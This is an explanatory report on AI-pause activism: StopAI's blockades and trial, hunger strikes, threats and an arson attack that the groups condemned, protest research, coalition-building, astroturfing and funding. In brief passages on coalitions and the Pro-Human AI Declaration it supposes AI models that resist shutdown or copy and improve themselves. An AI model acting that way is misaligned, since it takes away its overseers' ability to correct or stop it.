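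StopAI's members have often cited *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. But these campaigns aimed to overthrow governments or win independence, so we can infer little from the percentages about a campaign to regulate an industry.

The practical case against violence is fragile by itself, because it gives someone who has decided that violence would work just this once no reason to hold back. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* therefore adds a moral case, calling violence contrary to the group's aims and, "more to the point", morally wrong. A rule without exceptions also has a practical advantage, because frightened people are poor judges of when an exception is justified.

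### StopAI's blockades and the trial

StopAI's members began blocking OpenAI's doors in October 2024. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account of the best-documented blockade, on 22 February 2025. Protesters chained and locked the front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could continue on the pavement a few feet away. When they refused to move, officers cited them and cut the chain.

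The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the office was closed, so it can hardly have delayed OpenAI's work. The protesters wanted attention and hoped a trial would bring more. Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn readily admitted stopping business at OpenAI. In November 2025, a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news.

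Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives. American courts usually accept a necessity defence only if the defendant had no reasonable legal alternative and the act could be expected to prevent the harm. Locking a closed office does not easily meet either condition, especially when the police have just offered the protesters a legal place to stand.

In 2026 Kaufmyn became the first of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence, but the jury convicted her of all four misdemeanours. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. He also ordered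 her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and allowed her to do 128 hours of community service instead of paying fines and fees.

Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) overstates her claim to be first. Police had already jailed Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly returning to OpenAI against a judge's order, though he was awaiting trial rather than serving a sentence.

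The blockades brought StopAI publicity but few people. About 20 protesters came to the press conference about Kaufmyn's sentence, where she said the group was turning from AI executives to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies." An organiser following PauseAI's planning guide would have started by asking who could grant the demand.

Others have since tried similar tactics. In August 2026, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being removed, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

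### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in early September 2025. He had left StopAI the month before amid internal disputes, according to UnHerd, though reporters continued to describe him as a member. Michaël Trazzi soon began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join Trazzi on the third day, as Dazed reported.

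Particle News reports that Reichstadter gave Anthropic a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to halt frontier development immediately. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would release no new frontier models if its rivals made the same commitment. Trazzi's demand was better because Hassabis could grant it in one sentence, and DeepMind would not have to give anything up unless its competitors stopped too.

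Trazzi ended his fast after about a week. He had fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Reichstadter and Sheremet were still fasting at that point. Both companies kept releasing models, Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the end of the month and Google with Gemini 3 in November. The strikers did get press coverage in both countries, and Trazzi said DeepMind employees were among those who had offered support.

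Hunger strikers tend to have most power over authorities who are responsible for keeping them alive, such as prison governors. A company has much less responsibility for a striker on the pavement who is free to go home. A group that supports a hunger strike anyway should make sure that a doctor monitors the striker and that the striker has agreed beforehand when to stop. Friends should also make it easy to stop early and not praise each extra day in public, because that praise makes stopping harder.

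### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors. According to an internal message reported by WIRED, a man from StopAI had expressed interest in physically harming staff. StopAI identified him as Kirchner. It said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money and had made statements renouncing nonviolence, and that it had expelled him. Callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, although StopAI said it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI's security team saw no sign of "active threat activity", and no attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

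On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the suspect is a 20-year-old from Texas who faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder. Prosecutors say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and had written against AI companies. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

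The suspect had slight ties to both groups. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had held no role and attended no events. StopAI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would.

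Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's statement was useful to reporters because it gave exact facts, including awkward ones. It also included several paragraphs arguing for PauseAI's cause, which could have waited.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argues that the real danger is isolated, desperate people with no community to urge restraint. The Altman case doesn't settle the argument, because the suspect had read extreme warnings but had also found two groups offering peaceful things to do, and took part in neither. Campaigners who believe the warnings can't reasonably be expected to keep quiet, but they can avoid presenting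 a guess about the date of extinction as fact, and can always mention something useful the listener could do.

Most other recent attacks on technology seem to have no connection with AI safety groups. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) lists a shooting in Indianapolis reportedly linked to a data centre dispute, and a German group's burning of power cables, which left thousands of Berliners without electricity. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguishes people who want to eradicate technology from those who want governments to regulate it. He warns that treating lawful critics as a security threat would strengthen the extremists' story.

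### How disruption can hurt one group and help another

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, provides the clearest evidence that extreme tactics reduce support for a group. In six experiments, people read about protesters who acted moderately or did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Readers supported the extreme protesters less in all six. In five, they also became less supportive of the cause, which is evidence against some activists' claim that it doesn't matter if the public hates their methods.

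An earlier draft of the paper gives figures for an experiment about an invented animal rights group. Average support was 3.07 when the activists marched peacefully, 2.60 when they did something illegal, such as breaking into a testing facility, and 2.62 when they went further. Support fell only at the first illegal step, but readers identified less with the activists at each step (2.70, then 2.48, then 2.28).

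Two of the same researchers then worked with Brent Simpson to study how radical groups affect support for moderate groups in the same cause. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more because it seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

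This is a positive radical flank effect, a gain in support for moderate groups caused by more extreme groups in the same cause. The two papers are compatible, because a blockade could reduce sympathy for StopAI and slightly increase it for PauseAI.

In a 2024 paper, Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest*, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. But the protests may not have caused these changes, because a United Nations climate summit began the same week and the survey had no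 comparison group that missed the protests. Climate Emergency Fund also has a stake in the result, because it raises money for disruptive climate protest and helped to fund Just Stop Oil.

Its review fairly criticises experiments like Feinberg's because reading one description is very unlike seeing weeks of news. The criticism applies equally to the experiments that found a benefit for moderates. The review also cites a German study in which people were 1.2% more likely to report concern about the climate in the fortnight after a protest, with no sign that disruptive protests backfired.

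The broadest comparison of how outsiders respond to violent and nonviolent movements is a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments by Orazani and colleagues, which found that nonviolent movements attracted more support. There are exceptions in politics. Climate Emergency Fund cites research on the Vietnam War which found that disruptive protests, often including violence or property destruction, led to more votes for peace in Congress, though they also seemed to slow the pace of voting.

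Moderates can benefit from a radical group's disruption only if the public can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth was a household name in Britain long before Just Stop Oil existed. PauseAI and StopAI, however, are little known, their names are similar, and StopAI's founders came from PauseAI. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters questioned both groups together, though the suspect belonged to neither. Disruption could therefore easily hurt both groups, and violence almost certainly would. A moderate group that privately welcomed another group's blockade, hoping to look reasonable by comparison, would also risk losing the separation it needs to benefit.

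### Safeguards and how they fail

PauseAI US has unusually detailed rules. Its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers plan protests with the authorities and the site's security staff, and ban placards with words or images, such as blood, that somebody could read as a threat. One volunteer makes sure the crowd doesn't block the pavement.

Rules like these can keep an event orderly, but someone who signs them may no longer believe in them a year later. Kirchner had publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times, and his friends believed him. A written rule is still useful because the group then knows what to do when someone breaks it. The rule should therefore cover threats and harassment as well as attacks, and state the penalty.

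Screening is most likely to fail with people a group already trusts. Elmore says that PauseAI vets its volunteers, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home had only joined an open chat server. At StopAI, the alarm concerned a co-founder, and it helped that another member was able to refuse him money. Requiring two people to approve any payment can make this safeguard more reliable. Screening should focus on conduct, such as threats or attempts to intimidate colleagues. Asking about mental illness would be unfair, since most people with a mental illness are never violent, and it would discourage members from seeking help.

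Online moderators often have to judge ambiguous messages. In December 2025 the suspect wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." An organiser might write the same thing before a letter-writing evening. According to The Decoder (2026), a moderator warned the suspect that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The warning was a reasonable response to the message, but nobody on the server could see everything else he was saying. Lubrano reports that in a podcast interview months before the attack, the suspect had suggested violence against chief executives.

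A warning or ban can also end the group's only contact with someone. After StopAI enforced its rule with a firm answer, the man went quiet. When a message is worrying, a moderator could save a copy, tell a second person, and ask the writer privately what they meant. Moderators should not delete the messages of someone who may have committed a crime. PauseAI's moderators began deleting such messages after the attack, as part of the group's normal ban process, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them.

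Stewards can keep the group's own members to the plan, but they have no power over a stranger who ignores them, so they may have to move the crowd away, end the protest or call the police. Stewards also can't do anything about what happens between protests, which is when both serious incidents developed.

StopAI's experience shows how hard it is to respond to a member who alarms the others. After the alleged assault on a Sunday, members called the police, but nothing came of it. Kirchner apologised, and the group handled the matter privately for a few days. On Friday he missed a court hearing, and members found his flat unlocked and empty. They alerted the police again and warned the AI companies. They did several difficult things right, but they had to improvise a procedure during a crisis involving a friend.

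A group can decide in advance how to respond if a member may become violent. Two named people who aren't close to the member should take charge, write down what happened, and remove the member's access to money and accounts the same day. If there is a credible threat, they should call the police and warn the people at risk without waiting for a group decision. Someone the member trusts can stay in touch if it is safe. The procedure can fail because friends play down what they have seen, or because members report people just for being angry and strange. It helps to agree that members must always report specific threats, attempts to get weapons, and assaults.

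Care for people in despair should start much earlier. Kirchner often talked about AI killing his sister, and a fellow activist had urged him to slow down and take a breath. An organiser can invite a distressed volunteer to take a break, spend time with them on something unrelated to AI, and encourage them to see a doctor. Other activists may be poor at this because they aren't clinicians, they share the fear, and they may treat panic as clear thinking. Somebody losing touch with reality needs urgent medical help, and another campaign task could make things worse.

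## Working with groups that have other worries about AI

Few people will join a march or blockade over the risk that AI causes human extinction, but many more already worry about AI for other reasons, such as a threatened job, a child who confides in a chatbot or a data centre planned for the next village. They often belong to unions, churches, parents' associations or climate groups. Campaigners on extinction risk can reach them through these organisations, but the organisations have their own demands and may think extinction is a fantasy.

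### Why the groups need each other

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk (extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) came last overall.

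Nobody checked whether the people in this test later took any action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also took place in October 2025, almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the alarming news around it. Still, a volunteer choosing a leaflet for a busy high street has good reason to take the one about jobs.

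A group worried about extinction from AI can gain experience and contacts from its allies, whose members may already know how to run a phone campaign and whose leaders may already know the local lawmaker. In return, the allies get people who can explain the technology, volunteers for their own events and another argument for regulating companies they distrust. The group can also support its allies' causes. The Economic Policy Institute lists the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, among the signatories of a statement on AI and workers, alongside the Service Employees International Union.

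Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, found considerable common ground between researchers who study present harms, such as biased automated decisions, and those who fear losing control of AI. Both groups doubt that companies take responsibility seriously and support many of the same policies. One of their deepest disagreements is over how likely AI is to escape human control.

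An alliance will probably hold as long as one rule serves everybody. Testing AI systems before release, for example, could protect a teenager from a manipulative chatbot and also reveal a model that resists shutdown. The alliance is more likely to break when one partner can get what it wants without the others getting what they want. Villagers who oppose a data centre might stop campaigning once the developer builds it elsewhere, and a union might accept very powerful AI in return for a share of the profits. Neither deal would make extinction less likely. An organiser should therefore ask early what offer would satisfy the other group.

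### Four ways to work together

| Choice | What the groups agree on | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying separate | Nothing, though they may swap information | Each keeps its own message | Lawmakers hear several small complaints |
| Joint event | A date, a place and a slogan | Quick to arrange and easy to end | Journalists may not learn what the crowd wants |
| Shared demand | One decision, which each group may want for its own reasons | A lawmaker gets the same request from many kinds of voter | Each group has to leave out things its members care about |
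| Loose coalition | A list of principles that covers everyone's priorities | Almost anyone can join | Politicians and partners can pick the parts they like |

A small local group should probably start with a joint event, because if it goes badly the group has lost only a day. Large organisations sometimes go further and create a new body with its own staff. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for example, has a chief executive, more than 50 member organisations and separate programmes for policy and messaging. The coalition is not the same thing as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, despite the similar names.

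### PauseAI and Pull The Plug in London

Pull The Plug started at the end of 2025. According to Transformer, its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who also helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public would hear evidence and decide how AI should develop.

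The group organised the London march of February 2026 with PauseAI. Transformer found that the invitation had reached well beyond people who follow AI policy. Marchers often complained about data centres and water, and three picture-book authors and illustrators feared that AI would replace them. Lurken told Transformer that there were good points on both sides and that nobody had to choose between present harms and future ones.

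PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," and listed their concerns as safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity. He said they shared the conclusion that AI should slow down. His list includes extinction only as part of "safety", although Transformer reports that PauseAI's leaders also spoke about existential risk during the day. The slogan leaves out the treaty and the condition for ending a pause, the parts of PauseAI's demand that governments would have to negotiate.

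The two groups' full demands could conflict. PauseAI wants to pause the development of more capable AI, while Pull The Plug wants a citizens' assembly to make binding decisions about AI. An assembly might hear all the evidence and vote to keep building more capable AI, with better protection for workers. PauseAI would then have to oppose a decision that its ally had campaigned to make binding. This problem is distant, since calls for such assemblies on climate and the economy have rarely got far. A slogan was enough for a one-day march, but the conflict would matter much more if the groups tried to draft a bill together.

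### Irreplaceable's platform and partners

Irreplaceable has a three-part platform. "A say" means that ordinary Americans should decide how and where to use AI. "A stake" means an economy that works for everyone, not only for AI companies and their executives. "A slowdown" means preventing the development of AI that poses "existential risks to humans and the planet".

The platform therefore covers extinction, but under a mild name. The word "superintelligence" isn't on the group's home page, although its careers page lists preventing dangerous superintelligence as one of the group's three aims. The platform doesn't specify which systems the slowdown would cover, what would end it, or how to get China to slow down too.

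About twenty organisations joined Irreplaceable's October walkout as partners, but only a few, such as Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, exist mainly to campaign on AI. Others include the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and National Nurses United, a union. The union's own AI campaign is against Palantir, a data analysis company, and in August its members demanded that hospitals and elected officials cut ties with the company (National Nurses United, *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, 2026). In an earlier statement published by the AI Now Institute, the union's president objected to hospitals trying out untested AI on patients and using it to cut labour costs. In the same statement, Public Citizen, a consumer group, called for "rules and accountability" after a proposal to stop states from regulating AI failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1.

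These complaints are about what companies do with AI today. But the walkout's web page put the partners' names above a quotation from Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who thinks AI "might kill everyone". A nurse who opposes Palantir could be surprised to see her union's name there. Joining one day of action doesn't show that all the partners endorse the slowdown. Irreplaceable will find out whether they do when it writes a shared agenda with groups like these, which it plans to do in 2027.

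### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute brought together a much wider coalition. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a coalition of progressives, unions, faith groups and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute, says the coalition drafted its declaration at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have now signed it.

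*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* takes a position on superintelligence close to PauseAI's. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It would also rule out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

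The text never uses the word "extinction". The preamble warns of risks to social stability, national security, privacy, childhood and faith. The principles come closest to mentioning mass deaths in two clauses, one on weapons of mass destruction and one on criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause "catastrophic harm". A conservative pastor and a union official can therefore both sign without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone. The text also omits data centres, so a group campaigning about electricity bills or water would not find its main grievance there.

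Signatories agree only with "the spirit of" the principles. One of them is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, so signing evidently doesn't require anyone to stop building advanced AI. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, stated its reservations more openly in a published supplement. It supports the spirit of the declaration but says nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable, and it lists eight policies, such as wider collective bargaining. Other hesitant partners could do the same, so that everyone can see what they have and haven't accepted.

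A poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, found that 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until somebody proves it safe, while 73% wanted to protect children from manipulative AI. Support differed by only four points, yet messages about children did much better than those about existential risk in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Salience probably explains this. People readily support a ban when a pollster asks, but a threat to children is more likely to make them write to somebody.

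### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some possible allies think talk of extinction does damage. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, considers it a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that neglects the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and instead pays people to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones. Greenwood argues that Americans are anxious about jobs, data centres and scams, while the best-funded safety organisations talk about other things.

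Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different risks.

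The items about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on views of present harms was less consistent:

| Experiment | People | Change in views of present harms after reading about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 | AI's capability to cause them: +0.18 out of 5 |
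| May 2024 | 3,000 | Likelihood: +0.36 out of 10; impact if they happened: −0.42 out of 10 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 | Capability: +0.12 out of 5; likelihood: +0.07 out of 10; impact: +0.11 out of 10 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was clearly statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments, but it just missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The larger third experiment found no such fall, so it may well have been due to chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

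These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. Critics can fairly reply that their main complaint is about institutions. A foundation has a limited budget to divide among these concerns, even if its staff care about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

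There is less evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's current problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds the claim that it does largely unsupported, and cites California in 2024, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. One governor's choices don't show what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction, and the paper acknowledges that there may be some trade-offs.

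Coalition partners can at least check whether some members' concerns are crowding out others' in their joint work. If they hold ten joint meetings with lawmakers and run out of time in most of them before anyone mentions patients or artists, the nurses and illustrators in the coalition have a legitimate complaint.

### Diluting the demand or tying it to a party

A long platform lets politicians support the easy parts and ignore the rest. The declaration has more than 30 principles, so a senator could back labels for AI-generated images and tell the signatories that she had acted on their declaration, while doing nothing about superintelligence. Irreplaceable's three demands are easier to check, but the platform doesn't rank them, so the partners could split over a bill that offered a say and a stake without a slowdown.

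A broad coalition can campaign for a single proposal. The nuclear freeze campaign, as Lovely recounts, united unions, advocates of a balanced budget, retired admirals and Hollywood celebrities behind one. It grew out of the antiwar left but deliberately sought support from both parties. The historian Henry Maar calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". Supporters had very different reasons for wanting a freeze, but they all asked lawmakers for the same thing.

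Irreplaceable's partners are mostly on the left, including Women's March and the campaign Schools Drop ICE. The group also collects donations through ActBlue, a payment platform for Democrats and progressive causes. Left-leaning partners can bring out students quickly, but a Republican lawmaker may conclude that nothing he does will win their votes. This could be awkward for Humans in Control (2026), which describes itself as cross-partisan. If garrison is right that strict regulation is popular enough to survive a partisan fight, these ties will do little harm. Campaigners who aren't sure can protect themselves by finding conservative partners early.

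Bannon's signature makes the declaration hard to dismiss as a Democratic project, though some progressives will refuse to sign anything he has signed. A local group can get much of the same benefit without a famous name. A lawmaker will probably remember a joint visit from a Baptist church and a teachers' union.

### The charge of astroturfing

Astroturfing, named after the artificial grass brand AstroTurf, means disguising a sponsor's campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. It deceives by hiding the sponsor, or by presenting people as independent when they are following a script. Money alone doesn't make a campaign astroturf, since unions and charities pay organisers too.

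As warnings about AI spread in September 2026, conservative sites repeatedly suggested that somebody was orchestrating them. Two HotAir headlines did so: Strom (2026), *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?*, and Welborn (2026), *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. On 1 October, Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, criticised the Future of Life Institute for its part in events that brought Senator Sanders together with Chinese academics, and with Bannon and Hollywood actors. These joint appearances are not evidence that anyone paid the protesters.

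The evidence about advertising is better. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Who is making us anxious about AI?", reports that the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into advertisements in key American states. The advertisements included the story of a mother whose child had died by suicide. A public relations firm sought out construction workers, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos for a campaign called Protect What's Human. The declaration's website sends people to that campaign to join a mailing list.

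Huxiu also describes an offer to Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who makes popular science videos. An agency wanted her to warn that AI would soon destroy humanity, and its script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. The agency would not name its client, and she refused. If she had accepted, the video would have been astroturfing by any definition.

Opponents of regulation use the same methods. According to Huxiu, a group called Build American AI offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic post. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose any payment. One post with a disclosure named Build American AI, which is connected to OpenAI's president,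 Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a critic of the AI industry, but it has published the data behind its investigation.

The industry also has far more money for elections. Blavity reports that Leading the Future, a political fund whose supporters include Andreessen's firm and Brockman, had raised more than $100 million, compared with about $5 million for Guardrails Alliance, which favours AI safety rules. Funds like these have to name their donors, so they are not astroturf.

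The critics are therefore right that wealthy organisations pay for some of the alarm, although they could say the same about much of the optimism. Their charge fits the citizen groups less well. PauseAI said in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it had money only until October 2026, which would be unusual for a front group secretly funded by a billionaire. Irreplaceable is harder to judge. Activists and unions founded it, but its home page, plan and careers page don't name any major donors.

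The groups have mostly answered this charge by pointing to their supporters. Irreplaceable ends its plan with "They have the money. We have each other", though that line is about AI companies and doesn't address the charge. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the movement an "immune response" to the companies' race to replace people. A sceptic can't learn from either remark who pays for what. Publishing a list of large donors and labelling every paid post would be much more convincing.

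### Testing a coalition before joining

Groups can find out whether they are ready to work together by writing a one-page agreement before anyone designs a poster.

The partners' written agreement should begin by stating their shared demand in one or two sentences. Each partner then reads the demand to its members and asks what they think it means. If nurses take "slow down AI" to mean keeping untested software out of hospitals, while PauseAI's members take it to mean a treaty, the wording is good enough for a march but not for a meeting with a senator. The agreement should also list what the partners disagree about and who is paying for the event.

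Any partner should be able to leave without giving a reason, and the organisers should take its name off the website within a day. Partners also need the right to sit out a single action, because a union that supports a march may not want to be associated with a hunger strike. Each group should keep its own contact list so that it can still reach its members if it leaves.

When talking to journalists, anyone can repeat the shared demand, but otherwise speakers should answer only for their own group. The partners can rehearse their answers to the most awkward question, which is probably whether they all believe AI will kill everyone. A nurse might say, "My union is here because hospitals are using software that nobody has tested properly. Ask PauseAI about extinction." If she would be embarrassed to send a reporter to PauseAI, the two groups should probably keep working separately.

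## Funding a campaign and measuring its effect

A union considering joining a campaign will want to know who pays for it, and a donor will want to know what the money achieves. Organisers can usually say how many emails their members sent, but they find it much harder to show that the emails changed a law or that the law made AI safer.

### What campaigns cost

PauseAI has run its international organisation on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. That is about $200,000 a year for a federation with groups in more than 15 countries, which is possible only because volunteers do most of the work. In mid-2026, when it had enough money to last until October, PauseAI told donors what it would do with three different budgets:

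| Annual budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team and two PauseCons a year |
| About $1 million | Directors of operations, policy and fundraising; two regional organisers; seed money for new chapters |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers; public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU; the first paid advertising; roughly ten times as much money for chapters |

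Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, is more than 80% confident that ten times the funding would build a large and effective movement within two years. He knows the organisation well, but he would also be spending the money. Training good organisers also takes time, however much a group can pay them.

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI Global paid for all of it until the middle of 2026, when the chapter had to start raising its own money. Its first appeal brought in about £5,000 from individuals, enough for two or three weeks. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, and PauseAI calls it the first self-sustaining chapter. Membership fees alone rarely cover salaries, though. A hundred people paying €10 a month would raise €12,000 a year, so even a successful chapter probably needs some larger gifts.

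ControlAI's campaign is more expensive because paid staff do the central work. If each employee costs £80,000 a year, including tax, office space and travel, a staff of 9 to 15 would cost between £720,000 and £1.2 million a year, before any spending on advertising or videos. The three people who lobbied British politicians for sixteen months would have cost £320,000, or about £2,700 for each signature they secured. These are estimates from staff numbers, so a donor should ask ControlAI for its accounts.

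Local groups need much less money. PauseAI gives its chapters microgrants, small sums for a single project. A few hundred pounds can cover a room, a thousand leaflets and a speaker's train fare, so volunteers don't have to pay for an event themselves or cancel it. The application should be short, because three evenings spent applying for £200 would be better spent recruiting. The organiser should still report how many people came and how many returned for the next meeting.

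### Charities, advocacy groups and super PACs

American groups have to choose a legal form, which determines how much they can lobby and whether they can take part in elections. The two main forms are named after sections of the tax code. A super PAC is a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Super PAC |
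|---|---|---|---|
| Tax relief for donors | Usually | Usually not | No |
| Lobbying for or against a bill | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its main purpose |
| Supporting or opposing candidates | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as the main activity | Unlimited, if independent of candidates |
| Naming donors publicly | Usually not required | Usually not required | Required |

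Most charities can opt for a fixed limit on lobbying, which lets them spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on it, 15% of the next $500,000 and smaller shares above that. Up to a quarter of this limit can go towards urging the general public to contact lawmakers about particular legislation. A charity with a budget of $1 million could therefore spend $175,000 on lobbying, including up to $43,750 on such appeals. Money spent asking its own members to contact lawmakers counts only towards the larger limit.

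These rules suit groups that rely on volunteers, because they limit only spending. A hundred unpaid members can phone Congress without using any of the allowance, although the salary of the employee who organises them counts. A charity can also spend freely on explaining AI risk, as long as the explanation doesn't become an appeal for or against a bill.

A charity can most easily get into trouble over elections. A volunteer who hands out a leaflet in the charity's name saying "Vote for the candidate who will stop superintelligence" could put its tax status at risk. Many organisations therefore run a charity for education and a separate 501(c)(4) for politics. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, has an Action Fund. The two bodies need separate accounts, and a small group should speak to a lawyer before setting them up. Raising money for the 501(c)(4) is usually harder, because its donors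 get no tax relief and private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying.

### The argument that grassroots work is underfunded

In November 2026 Gates argued that grassroots groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, both as charities and as 501(c)(4) groups. Grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded area of all, given its urgency and potential. The argument depends heavily on timing. If the chance to slow AI down will not last long, and a group needs months to turn a donation into trained volunteers, the money has to arrive soon, and Gates wants it within weeks. A group that is always short of money may also get used to making small plans and fail to act when it has an unusual opportunity.

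Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large foundation. That is 60 times everything PauseAI has spent since 2023, but it doesn't show that the next dollar would do more good at PauseAI. An area can be short of money because donors have overlooked it or because they considered it and weren't convinced. Gates, a former full-time grassroots campaigner, thinks the problem is partly that donors don't know how little money grassroots groups get. Gates is well placed to know this but is hardly neutral.

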